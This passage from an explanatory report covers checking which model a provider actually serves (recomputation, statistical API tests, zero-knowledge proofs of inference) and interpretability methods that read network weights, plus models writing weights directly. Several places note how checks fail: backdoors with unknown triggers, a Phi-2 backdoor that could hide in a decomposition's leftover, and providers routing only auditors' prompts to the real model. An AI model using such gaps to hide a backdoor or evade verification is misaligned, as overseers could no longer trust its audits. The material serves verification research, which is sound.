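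A provider can also make inference deterministic. One way is batch-invariant computation, in which the program adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular inference engines vLLM and SGLang have both adopted this. *LLM-42* instead proposes generating tokens in the ordinary way, recomputing them consistently, and going back to the last matching token if the two results differ.

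### Recomputing a sample of outputs

Language models usually choose each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the server and the verifier first need to agree on a random seed. If the server is still not deterministic, the verifier has to decide how much disagreement to accept.

Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. The engine draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "yes" if it is below 0.6. Suppose also that rounding can move this boundary anywhere between 0.595 and 0.605, with every position equally likely. If the shared seed gives 0.3, every honest run picks "yes", so a "no" is suspicious. If it gives 0.599, honest runs pick "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, so neither is suspicious. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* calls the probabilities of each token across honest runs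 with the same seed the fixed-seed posterior distribution. The verifier can estimate this distribution from honest runs and flag replies with too many tokens that those runs would almost never produce.

The full check has four steps. The server logs its prompts, replies and seeds. After the server has committed to the log, the verifier picks a random sample of replies. A trusted machine loads the verified file and computes the probabilities at each position, using the server's own earlier tokens so that one disagreement doesn't affect the later comparisons. The verifier then compares the tokens, allowing for the tolerance.

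*DiFR* (2025) tested this kind of comparison. Within 300 tokens, its method distinguished 4-bit copies from the original model with an AUC above 0.999, which means a random sample from a 4-bit copy nearly always scored as more suspicious than one from the original. The method also detected sampling errors and simulated bugs, and it added no overhead for the provider. If the provider also sends compressed information about the network's activations, two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit copies.

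Recomputing 1% of replies takes roughly 1% of the original computation or less, because a GPU can check all the tokens of a finished reply at once. But sampling often misses rare changes. If a server alters a fraction f of its replies and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of including at least one altered reply is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With n = 300, the chance is 95% if the server alters 1% of its replies, but 0.03% if it alters one in a million.

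The verifier also needs a large machine and the weights, which few companies will hand over. *Maverick* (2026) reduces what a customer needs by checking the server's matrix multiplications with random projections of the weights. For example, suppose the matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the input x is (1, 1), so the correct result y is (3, 7). The customer chooses a secret vector r = (2, 5) and computes rW = (17, 24) in advance. For any later input, r·y must equal (rW)·x. Here both are 41. If the server returns (3, 8), r·y is 46 and the check fails. The customer never has to repeat the multiplication by W, and a server that doesn't know r can't reliably construct an error that passes the check.

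For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 GB of weights, the client stores only 3.3 GB, and the server does nothing beyond ordinary inference. Someone the client trusts must still compute the projections from the right weights.

### Statistical tests on API outputs

A customer who can use a hosted model only through an API, the interface that lets programs send it prompts, can test whether the model's replies follow the expected distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The customer collects replies to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, measures how much the two sets differ, and calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be if both sets came from the same model.

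For example, suppose an auditor asks a trusted copy of the model and the API for a random digit 100 times each. The trusted copy returns "7" 60 times and the API returns it 40 times. If the models were identical, a gap at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time. Real tests compare whole replies. The 2024 paper also published a million completions from five models, including quantized and watermarked variants, for developing better tests.

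*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It tested three of them on four benchmarks, using official API outputs as the reference. The models one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. A separate fingerprinting method also indicated a mismatch.

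The tests used a 5% significance level, so an honest service would fail about one in twenty, and a single failure is weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass does not certify faithful service beyond the samples tested. A provider could recognize the auditor's prompts and send only those to the real model. The tests would also miss a backdoor unless the prompts happened to include its trigger. A failure doesn't show whether the cause is a cheaper model, quantization or a change in the serving code.

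### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer who has neither the weights nor a GPU check a reply. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. It then sends the reply with a proof that the committed weights produce it from the customer's prompt. To make the proof, a program writes the computation as equations between integers. Random challenges then test many equations at once, much as the secret vector above tests a whole matrix product. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing, and the proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

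The main obstacle has been cost, which has fallen quickly:

| System | Model | Input | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens, on 32 CPU threads | 526 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | one inference | 388 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | 59 s |
| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |

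The DeepProve time comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the zkLLM time from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the VerInf time from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The hardware and inputs vary, so the times in the table are only roughly comparable.

Anthropic released FlashProve as a research prototype on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it proves about 110 tokens a second, including prompt tokens, on one H100, a data-centre GPU. That speed comes from proving 24 requests together, at about nine seconds per request. *Maverick* reports that a single proof takes 59 seconds. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Proving uses 72 to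 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Before the first proof, the provider needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens. By default, it proves only that one new token is the model's top choice. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

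*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies, including the random choice of tokens, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proof is 135 MiB. It also leaks information about the weights, and someone could reconstruct them after about 19,000 proofs, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

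Both systems replace floating-point arithmetic with integers, because integer sums come out the same in any order. The proof therefore applies to an integer version of the model, so the provider has to serve that version and can't simply attach the proof to the replies it already serves. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions and scored 1.4 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, for FlashProve, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This is expected, because if two versions disagree independently at 7% of positions, they agree on all of a 100-token reply less than once in a thousand tries.

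*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a faster method with weaker guarantees. The server commits to every intermediate value of the computation, then reveals only a few of them, along random paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. One check can miss a small change, but repeated checks are more likely to catch it.

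### What each check would catch

One check can detect what another misses. For example, attested software can re-hash the weights at intervals, which would detect a bit that flips after loading. But none of the checks would detect a backdoor already in the verified file, because they all use that file, or a version derived from it, as the reference.

| Check | Flipped bit in memory | Substituted or more quantized model | Altered serving code | Altered chip |
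|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-hashing in memory | Yes, at the next check | Only if the operator is honest | No | No |
| Attestation | Not after loading | Yes | Yes, if the hardware measures that code | No |
| Recomputing a sample | If it changes a sampled reply | Yes, usually within a few hundred tokens | If it changes a sampled reply | If it changes a sampled reply and the verifier's chip is sound |
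| Statistical tests | Only if the damage is widespread | Often | If typical replies change | Rarely |
| Proof of inference | If it changes a proved token | Yes | If it changes a proved token | If it changes a proved token |

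## Reading weights with interpretability methods

Most interpretability researchers study a network by recording its activations on many inputs and looking for patterns. Reading the weights directly might also reveal behaviour that none of those inputs triggers. Researchers can read weights without any data, but the results are misleading often enough that the newer methods all use data to decide which parts of the weights matter. Like testing, these methods can therefore miss some behaviour that the data doesn't trigger.

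### What a matrix reads and writes

The easiest matrix to interpret is the product of a column of numbers u and a row vᵀ, which mathematicians call a rank-1 matrix. Let u = (2, −1) and v = (1, 1):

W = u vᵀ, with rows (2, 2) and (−1, −1)

Multiplying W by an input x computes the weighted sum v·x and scales u by the result. For the input (3, 1), v·x is 4 and the output is (8, −4). For the input (1, −1), v·x is 0 and the output is (0, 0). The output depends only on how far the input points along v, and it always lies along u, so researchers say the matrix reads v and writes u. If an earlier layer used v to represent "the text is in French", and u made French words more likely, these four weights would implement a rule a person could understand.

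Vocabulary projection is a quick way to guess what a write direction does. A language model's last matrix, the unembedding, holds one direction for each token, and the model scores a token by multiplying its direction with the final activations. An analyst can instead multiply the token directions with the write direction u alone. If "oui" has the direction (1, 0) and "yes" has (0, 1), writing u = (2, −1) raises the score of "oui" and lowers that of "yes". Mor Geva and colleagues linked directions in the weights to output tokens this way in 2021 and 2022, as Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) recount in *Weights Read and Write Features*. The method ignores the layers between the matrix that writes u and the output, which can alter or cancel what was written.

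The matrices in language models usually have ranks in the hundreds or thousands, so an analyst has to split them into rank-1 parts first. Singular value decomposition (SVD) does this from the weights alone. It makes the read directions perpendicular to one another, does the same for the write directions, and sorts the parts by strength.

SVD finds perpendicular directions, but a network's jobs need not be perpendicular, and superposition forces them to overlap. Suppose a matrix does two jobs. One reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 0), and the other reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes (0, 1). The matrix's rows are then (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The strongest part that SVD finds reads (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two jobs' read directions, and writes equally to both outputs. The other part reads the difference between the two directions. Neither part matches a job the matrix does. A 2022 blog post described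 the SVDs of transformer weights as "highly interpretable" in its title, but Cao and colleagues consider the approach limited.

The same matrix can be split into a sum of parts in many ways, and studying its numbers more closely doesn't show which split to use. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) returns its input unchanged. It is the sum of a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. It is also the sum of a part that writes the average of the two numbers to both places and a part that adds half their difference to one place and subtracts it from the other. To choose between these descriptions, an analyst has to know how the rest of the network uses the matrix.

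### Multiplying the matrices of an attention head

An attention head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed studying them in pairs. If x is the activation at the current token and y the activation at an earlier one, the attention score is

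(W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

so an analyst can read the product W_Qᵀ W_K instead of the two matrices separately.

For example, suppose an opening bracket has the activation (1, 0), every other token has (0, 1), and the product has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 0). The score is then 3 when the current token is not an opening bracket but the earlier token is, and 0 for every other pair. If the current token is not an opening bracket and one of four earlier tokens is, the head gives that bracket e³/(e³ + 3), or 87%, of its attention. The other product, W_O W_V, shows what the head copies. If it maps (1, 0) to the unembedding direction of a closing bracket, the head makes a closing bracket more likely after an opening one.

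Two complications make this harder in current models. First, many models rotate the queries and keys, so the product becomes W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K, where the rotation R_τ depends on the distance τ between the tokens (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). Second, several heads can carry out one computation together, so examining them one by one can miss it. In the small language model studied in that paper, one pair of rank-1 parts spans several heads in the same layer and makes them attend to the previous token.

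Tracing connections between layers by multiplication can also mislead. If one part writes u and a later part reads v, their product u·v is the "virtual weight" between them, and a large value suggests that the first part influences the second. But many features share a small number of dimensions, so some of these products are large by accident. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, calls these accidental products interference weights and notes that they can connect components that never interact on real data. For example, a part that responds to French text and a part that responds to chemical formulas might have a large virtual weight between them even though hardly any text activates both. Cao and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two parts are active together on real text.

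### What parameter decomposition requires

Parameter decomposition uses training to find how to split a network's weights into parts. It assumes that the network doesn't need every mechanism for every input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that uses one mechanism, possibly spread over several layers, to store the fact that the sky is blue. Some set of changes to the weights should then remove this fact without affecting unrelated answers.

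Imitating the network is more common than decomposing its parameters. A transcoder, for example, replaces a layer with a wider one whose units are easier to label. The replacement can produce the right outputs through a different computation from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes this in a small logical network with a known mechanism. Transcoders that spanned several layers turned the network's multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts. Parameter decomposition keeps the network's architecture and only rewrites its weights as a sum.

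Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, state four requirements for such a sum:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Anyone can remove the parts that are inactive on an input, in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.
- Each input activates as few parts as possible.

Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single part. The requirement that parts be removable "in any combination" rules out a less obvious cheat, which is to invent a separate part for every training text. Each part would give the right output for its own text and nothing else, and one leftover part would make the sum come out right. Each text would need only one part, but the result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. It fails the removal requirement because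 leaving some of the other texts' parts switched on disturbs the output.

The same requirement covers parts that cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as active.

### How the methods enforce the requirements

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts that are each as large as the full set of weights. One loss penalized the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. For each batch of inputs, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part influenced the output and kept only the most influential parts, which a second loss trained to reproduce the network's output. A third loss pushed each part to have low rank and span few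 layers. In three toy networks with known mechanisms, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons, the method recovered the mechanisms with small errors. But storing a hundred parts took a hundred times the memory of the network, and the method only tested removing all the inactive parts at once.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) made each part a rank-1 matrix, which takes far less memory. It trained a second network to predict a causal importance g for each part on each input, between 0 (removable) and 1 (needed). During training, the method multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 stays at full strength and a part with g = 0 can be anywhere from absent to fully present. The output should stay roughly the same whichever numbers are drawn. Because each part lies within one weight matrix, researchers must group parts afterwards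 to describe a mechanism that spans several matrices.

Christensen and Smith (2025) tried this in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* on a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the token that had followed it. In the model's first layer, the token after the earlier marker attends back to that marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it. The decomposition found one part in each query and key matrix, one in the first layer's value matrix, and eleven in the second layer's value matrix, which has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. It reproduced the model's outputs with fewer parts than an SVD-based approximation needed.

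Random removal rarely hits the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary, a program that uses gradients to search for the removal of inactive parts that changes the output most. Their method, VPD, minimizes a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalizes | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst removal the adversary finds | Removal in any combination |
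| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removal | Removal in any combination |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all parts, for a small power p | Few active parts |
| Frequency minimality | Parts that are active on many tokens | Simplicity |
| Leftover size | Weights that no part accounts for | Parts sum to the original |

The reconstruction losses measure how much the output changes using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of token probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

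Penalizing frequency is necessary because even a rank-1 matrix can do two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of parts that did one thing when v·x was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. Suppose such a part is active on 8 tokens, 4 for each job, with g = 1 each time. The importance minimality penalty is 8 whether one part does both jobs or two parts do one each. Frequency minimality multiplies each part's total by log₂(1 + total), so the penalty is 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25 for the combined part but only 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 19 for two separate parts, which favours splitting them.

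VPD meets the requirement that the parts sum to the original by treating whatever the rank-1 parts fail to cover as one more part of each matrix. It always counts this leftover as inactive. Training keeps the leftover's total squared weight small, but a small leftover can still be harmful. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2, for example, changed so few parameters that it would add very little to that total. If the trigger never appears in the data used for the decomposition, removing the backdoor changes no output that the method checks, so the mechanism could sit in the leftover or in a part that seems never to be active.

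### Results for a whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside its embeddings. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 parts across the model's 24 matrices and used about 10,000. Processing a token required 205 parts on average. Many parts have recognizable roles. For example, one part of a key matrix in the second layer responds to the word "it", and one part of a value matrix responds to conjunctions like "and" and "but".

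To measure faithfulness, they ran the network with some of its parts removed and compared how well it predicted text. They also worked out how much of the original training would have produced an equally good model:

| Weights used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Inactive parts randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
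| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.99 is substantial because the last improvements in training take the most compute. The model made up of only the active parts is about as good as the original was after 9% of its training.

The adversary does more damage. Its search for a harmful removal raised the KL divergence to 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly inactive parts therefore severely disrupts the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an adversary can exploit random noise in circuits the network isn't really using, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough. The method so far falls well short of proof, although it is still useful for finding mechanisms to test.

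One of their case studies shows how much the removal test matters. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Using simple removal, the researchers found 14 parts that predicted the bracket correctly, but these failed completely once the adversary could vary the others. Searching with the adversary produced a much larger explanation, which included parts of the second layer's attention. When the researchers removed those attention parts from the real model, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed them from the explanation and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed near 1, so a simple removal test would have suggested that the model doesn't need that layer.

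Two runs of VPD on the same network also find different parts. Vigouroux and Sharkey cite a comparison of two full decompositions that started from different random numbers. The best-matching parts had an average similarity of 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions, where 1 means identical. However, the number of parts in use, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the capacity eightfold. Transcoders used nearly all the capacity they were given, splitting broad features into ever narrower ones. VPD seems to measure something stable about how much machinery the network has, but it doesn't yet find one definitive list of parts.

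### Decomposing the weights for chosen inputs

Applying this method to the largest models would require scaling it up by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows the correct decomposition to check the result against. Decomposing only what the network uses on certain inputs takes less compute.

Christensen and Smith did this for GPT-2 small with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active parts. Suppressing those tied to a name made the model less likely to predict that person's sport, with little effect on other examples.

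Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that such a small dataset doesn't determine how the parts behave on other inputs. If every target input has the form (a, 0), a part that reads (1, 0) and a part that reads (1, 100) respond to these inputs identically, but the first responds to (0, 1) with 0 and the second with 100. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, therefore also trains on general text. Each matrix gets one large catch-all part for everything the target inputs don't use. The catch-all stays on for general text, but an adversary may remove any amount of it on the target inputs, so the small parts must reproduce the model's behavior on those inputs without it.

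They applied it to the same four-layer model, targeting CSS, the code that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made only of these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested. Targeted runs also produced more consistent results. When the target was just two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", two runs with different random starts produced closely matching parts. Of the 77 parts found for both lines together, 69 had a strong match in a separate decomposition of one line or the other.

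Vigouroux and Sharkey then used the two lines to test a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. Programmers nearly always abbreviate numpy to "np" and pandas to "pd". They picked two pairs of parts that seemed specific to these completions and swapped their write directions. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training had not optimized for this result, so it is better evidence of a real mechanism than good reconstruction would be. However, they tried only these two pairs, and fixed abbreviations are an easy case. The decomposition may also miss part of a mechanism if a network does the same job in two ways, finding one and leaving the other in the catch-all.

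The bigger limitation for an inspector is having to choose which behaviour to look for. An inspector who suspects a particular behaviour can collect inputs that produce it, unless it appears only in response to a trigger phrase they don't know.

### Using activations to decompose larger models

Cao and colleagues use activations to choose among the many possible decompositions of a matrix. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, learns a set of features from the model's activations and ties each feature to one rank-1 part, which is active only when the feature is present. Training compares the combined output of the active parts with the output of the original matrix, instead of comparing outputs at the end of the network, which lets the method handle deeper models.

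The method has been applied to Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, but only to one matrix, the attention output matrix of layer 17. The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed completely is GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 parts across 72 matrices.

To test whether the parts were interpretable, they showed a language model four texts that activated a part and one that belonged to another part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On the Qwen matrix, the language model was right 57% of the time for their method and 22% for VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. They also deleted parts from the weights to see whether this changed one chosen feature more than others. Deleting the parts their method selected was 6.7 times as selective as deleting random parts, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. In GPT-2 small, they recovered much of a well-known circuit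 that completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing one pair of query and key parts from the weights suppressed an attention pattern that the circuit depends on.

These results meet a looser standard than VPD's. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts sum to the original weights and that the decomposition hold up when parts are removed in any combination, after finding that the corresponding losses had mixed or negative effects. The parts reproduce what the matrix does on the training text, but they need not account for the rest of its weights. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder fits their definition of a decomposition, which makes reading weights harder to distinguish from imitating layers. The comparison with VPD is also imperfect, because it applies VPD to single matrices in models much larger than the one VPD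 was designed for.

### Training a network to be readable

A developer can also train a model so that its weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, so a person can follow them.

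They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark. Deleting such circuits severely harmed performance on their tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

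Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Reading the weights thus predicted a failure on inputs outside the original tests, as an inspector would want.

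Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. According to a later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by a member of the OpenAI team, describes having to train new models as an acceptable downside, because this training guarantees sparse connections without interference weights. Training only the activations to be sparse, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does, also makes neurons' meanings clearer, but it doesn't remove the connections between neurons.

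To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's quote signal from double to single and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. They call these results preliminary. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead looks for sparse structure in the weights of already trained models.

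A small circuit can still be wrong about how a model works. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* largely reproduced the smaller circuits with models trained on short stories, then applied the same search to the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the stories contain no such rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

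In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, and it often returned a circuit that chose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. That circuit failed when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time. The experiments set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which may have made the circuits less faithful than OpenAI's. The post attributes the failure to the search and leaves open whether sparse training itself works. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition recommends VPD's remedy, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on.

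In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) interpret single weights without choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To check the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose the prediction loss is 2.00 normally and 2.10 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.09, the rule misses 10%. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, misses at most 25%, and applies to no more than half of the text.

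They then repeated the check on ten text samples that had not been used to write the rules. The rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model, 9.6% in another sparse model, and 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed. A passing rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

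## Translating programs into weights and weights back into programs

Interpretability methods look for the program in a finished network. Translating a program into weights is easier, because whoever does it decides what each weight is for. The resulting networks have a known correct description, so they are good test cases for translating weights back into programs.

### Compiling an exact program

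Lindner and colleagues (2023) built a compiler called Tracr that produces the weights of a transformer without any training. Its input is a program in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), which Goworek and colleagues describe as a language designed to express what transformers compute. Here is a small program, written in the style of RASP, that gives the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

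```
is_x     = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0
so_far   = select every position up to the current one
fraction = average of is_x over so_far
```

For the text "x a x x", is_x is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the fraction is 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the activations, and the compiled network works roughly like this:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into activations, puts a 1 in the dimension for the token and a 1 in the dimension for its position. The third token gets a 1 under "x" and a 1 under "position 3".
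2. A neuron reads the "x" dimension with weight 1 and writes the result to the dimension for is_x.
3. An attention head does the selecting. Its query-key product holds a large number, say 100, for each pair of positions that the program selects, and 0 for the others. From position 3 the scores are 100, 100, 100 and 0, so the head gives a third of its attention to each of the first three positions and practically none to the fourth.
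4. The head's value and output matrices read is_x and write its average, (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, to the dimension for the fraction.

In these weights, no two variables share a dimension, so anyone who knows which dimension holds which variable can read off the program. Keeping the variables separate takes many more dimensions than a trained network would use. The bigger limitation is that someone has to write the program first.

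### Compiling a description in words

Many everyday tasks have no exact program. *Program-as-Weights (PAW)*, by Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, gives examples such as judging whether a review is positive and extracting the final answer from a messy chain of reasoning. Programmers usually send such tasks to a large language model over the internet, which costs money and can break when the provider changes its service.

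*Program-as-Weights* (2026; later version from July) compiles these jobs instead. The compiler, a language model with 4 billion parameters, reads a description such as "flag the log lines that need attention" and generates an adapter. The interpreter, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then uses the adapter to do the job on the user's own machine. A company with a million log lines would run the compiler once and the interpreter a million times. Unlike Tracr, this compiler is a trained network, so nothing guarantees that the adapter does the job described, and users have to test it like any other model.

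Earlier projects also trained models specifically to produce weights. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, trained a network that takes a prime number p and outputs the weights of a second network that computes (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. The second network should return 2 for 5 + 4 if p is 7, and 9 if p is 11. *NeuroGen* (2025) first trains a language model on many checkpoints, then has it generate weights from a description of the data, the task and the architecture.

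### Game-playing networks written by GPT-6 Astra

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model OpenAI had released in September, can write working weights without any such preparation. In what they call "weight-space programming", a language model reasons about what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and sets the weights accordingly, without a training loop. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain began repeating the experiments on 3 November and spent three days on them.

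For the writing experiments, Astra received the description and source code of a game from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. It had to give every weight of a small network in a single reply, without running code or testing the network. The baselines were networks of the same architecture that the MIT team had trained for 500 million steps with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a standard method of learning by trial and error.

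| Game | Astra, MIT's run | Astra, Turing runs | MIT's PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 | 25 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 on average | 55 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 89 |

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In Astra's network, the first layer predicts how far to the left or right of the paddle the ball will land, and the second layer picks the move that brings the paddle toward that spot. The network uses 6 of the 32 neurons in the first layer.

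One neuron is enough to show how a rule becomes weights. Suppose d is the column where the ball will land minus the paddle's column, and a neuron computes tanh(w·d), which stays between −1 and 1. With w = 0.3, the neuron outputs 0.29 for a ball landing one column to the right and 0.72 for three columns. With w = 200, it works like an "if" statement, outputting 1 for any ball to the right, −1 for any ball to the left, and 0 if the paddle is already in place. The weights into the second layer of Astra's network are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so that layer's neurons behave like on/off switches in much the same way.

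Astra might have reproduced a Breakout network from its training data. To test this, Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks for two altered versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. These networks averaged 515, while Astra's network for the normal game scored 0.5 on one version and 0 on the other, so Astra was evidently working from the code it had been given.

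They also asked several models to write the same strategies as ordinary Python programs. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could write a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks score half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Earlier models could already write programs that played the game, so the new ability is mainly translating a strategy into weights. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, can do this too. Two of its three networks for the mirrored game scored about 450, but in 5 of 9 runs it used up its output allowance before writing any weights. Among models with public weights, Kimi-K3.1-Pro had the best Breakout results. Its networks scored 19 to 68, although its programs averaged 439.

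We can infer little about training in general from the margin over PPO in Breakout, because the PPO baseline was probably weak. Goworek and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which a tuned PPO scored 679 on MinAtar Breakout, possibly under different conditions. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the MIT report lacks the obvious comparison with the same strategy written as code. In the Turing tests, every model's programs beat its networks.

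Go is a harder case. Working in a Python session, Astra wrote a 1.5-million-weight network for the 9×9 board that tracks features such as the number of empty points around each group of stones. When Astra built the network without running it, the network won 54–55% of 2,000 games against each of two small PPO networks. When Astra could run the network up to 50 times while building it, the win rate was 81–84%. Against a PPO network of the same size, the win rates were 26–43% without runs and 70–79% with them. Maier notes that each result comes from a single written network and that the MIT team did not test any of these networks against an established Go program.

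### Handwritten digits

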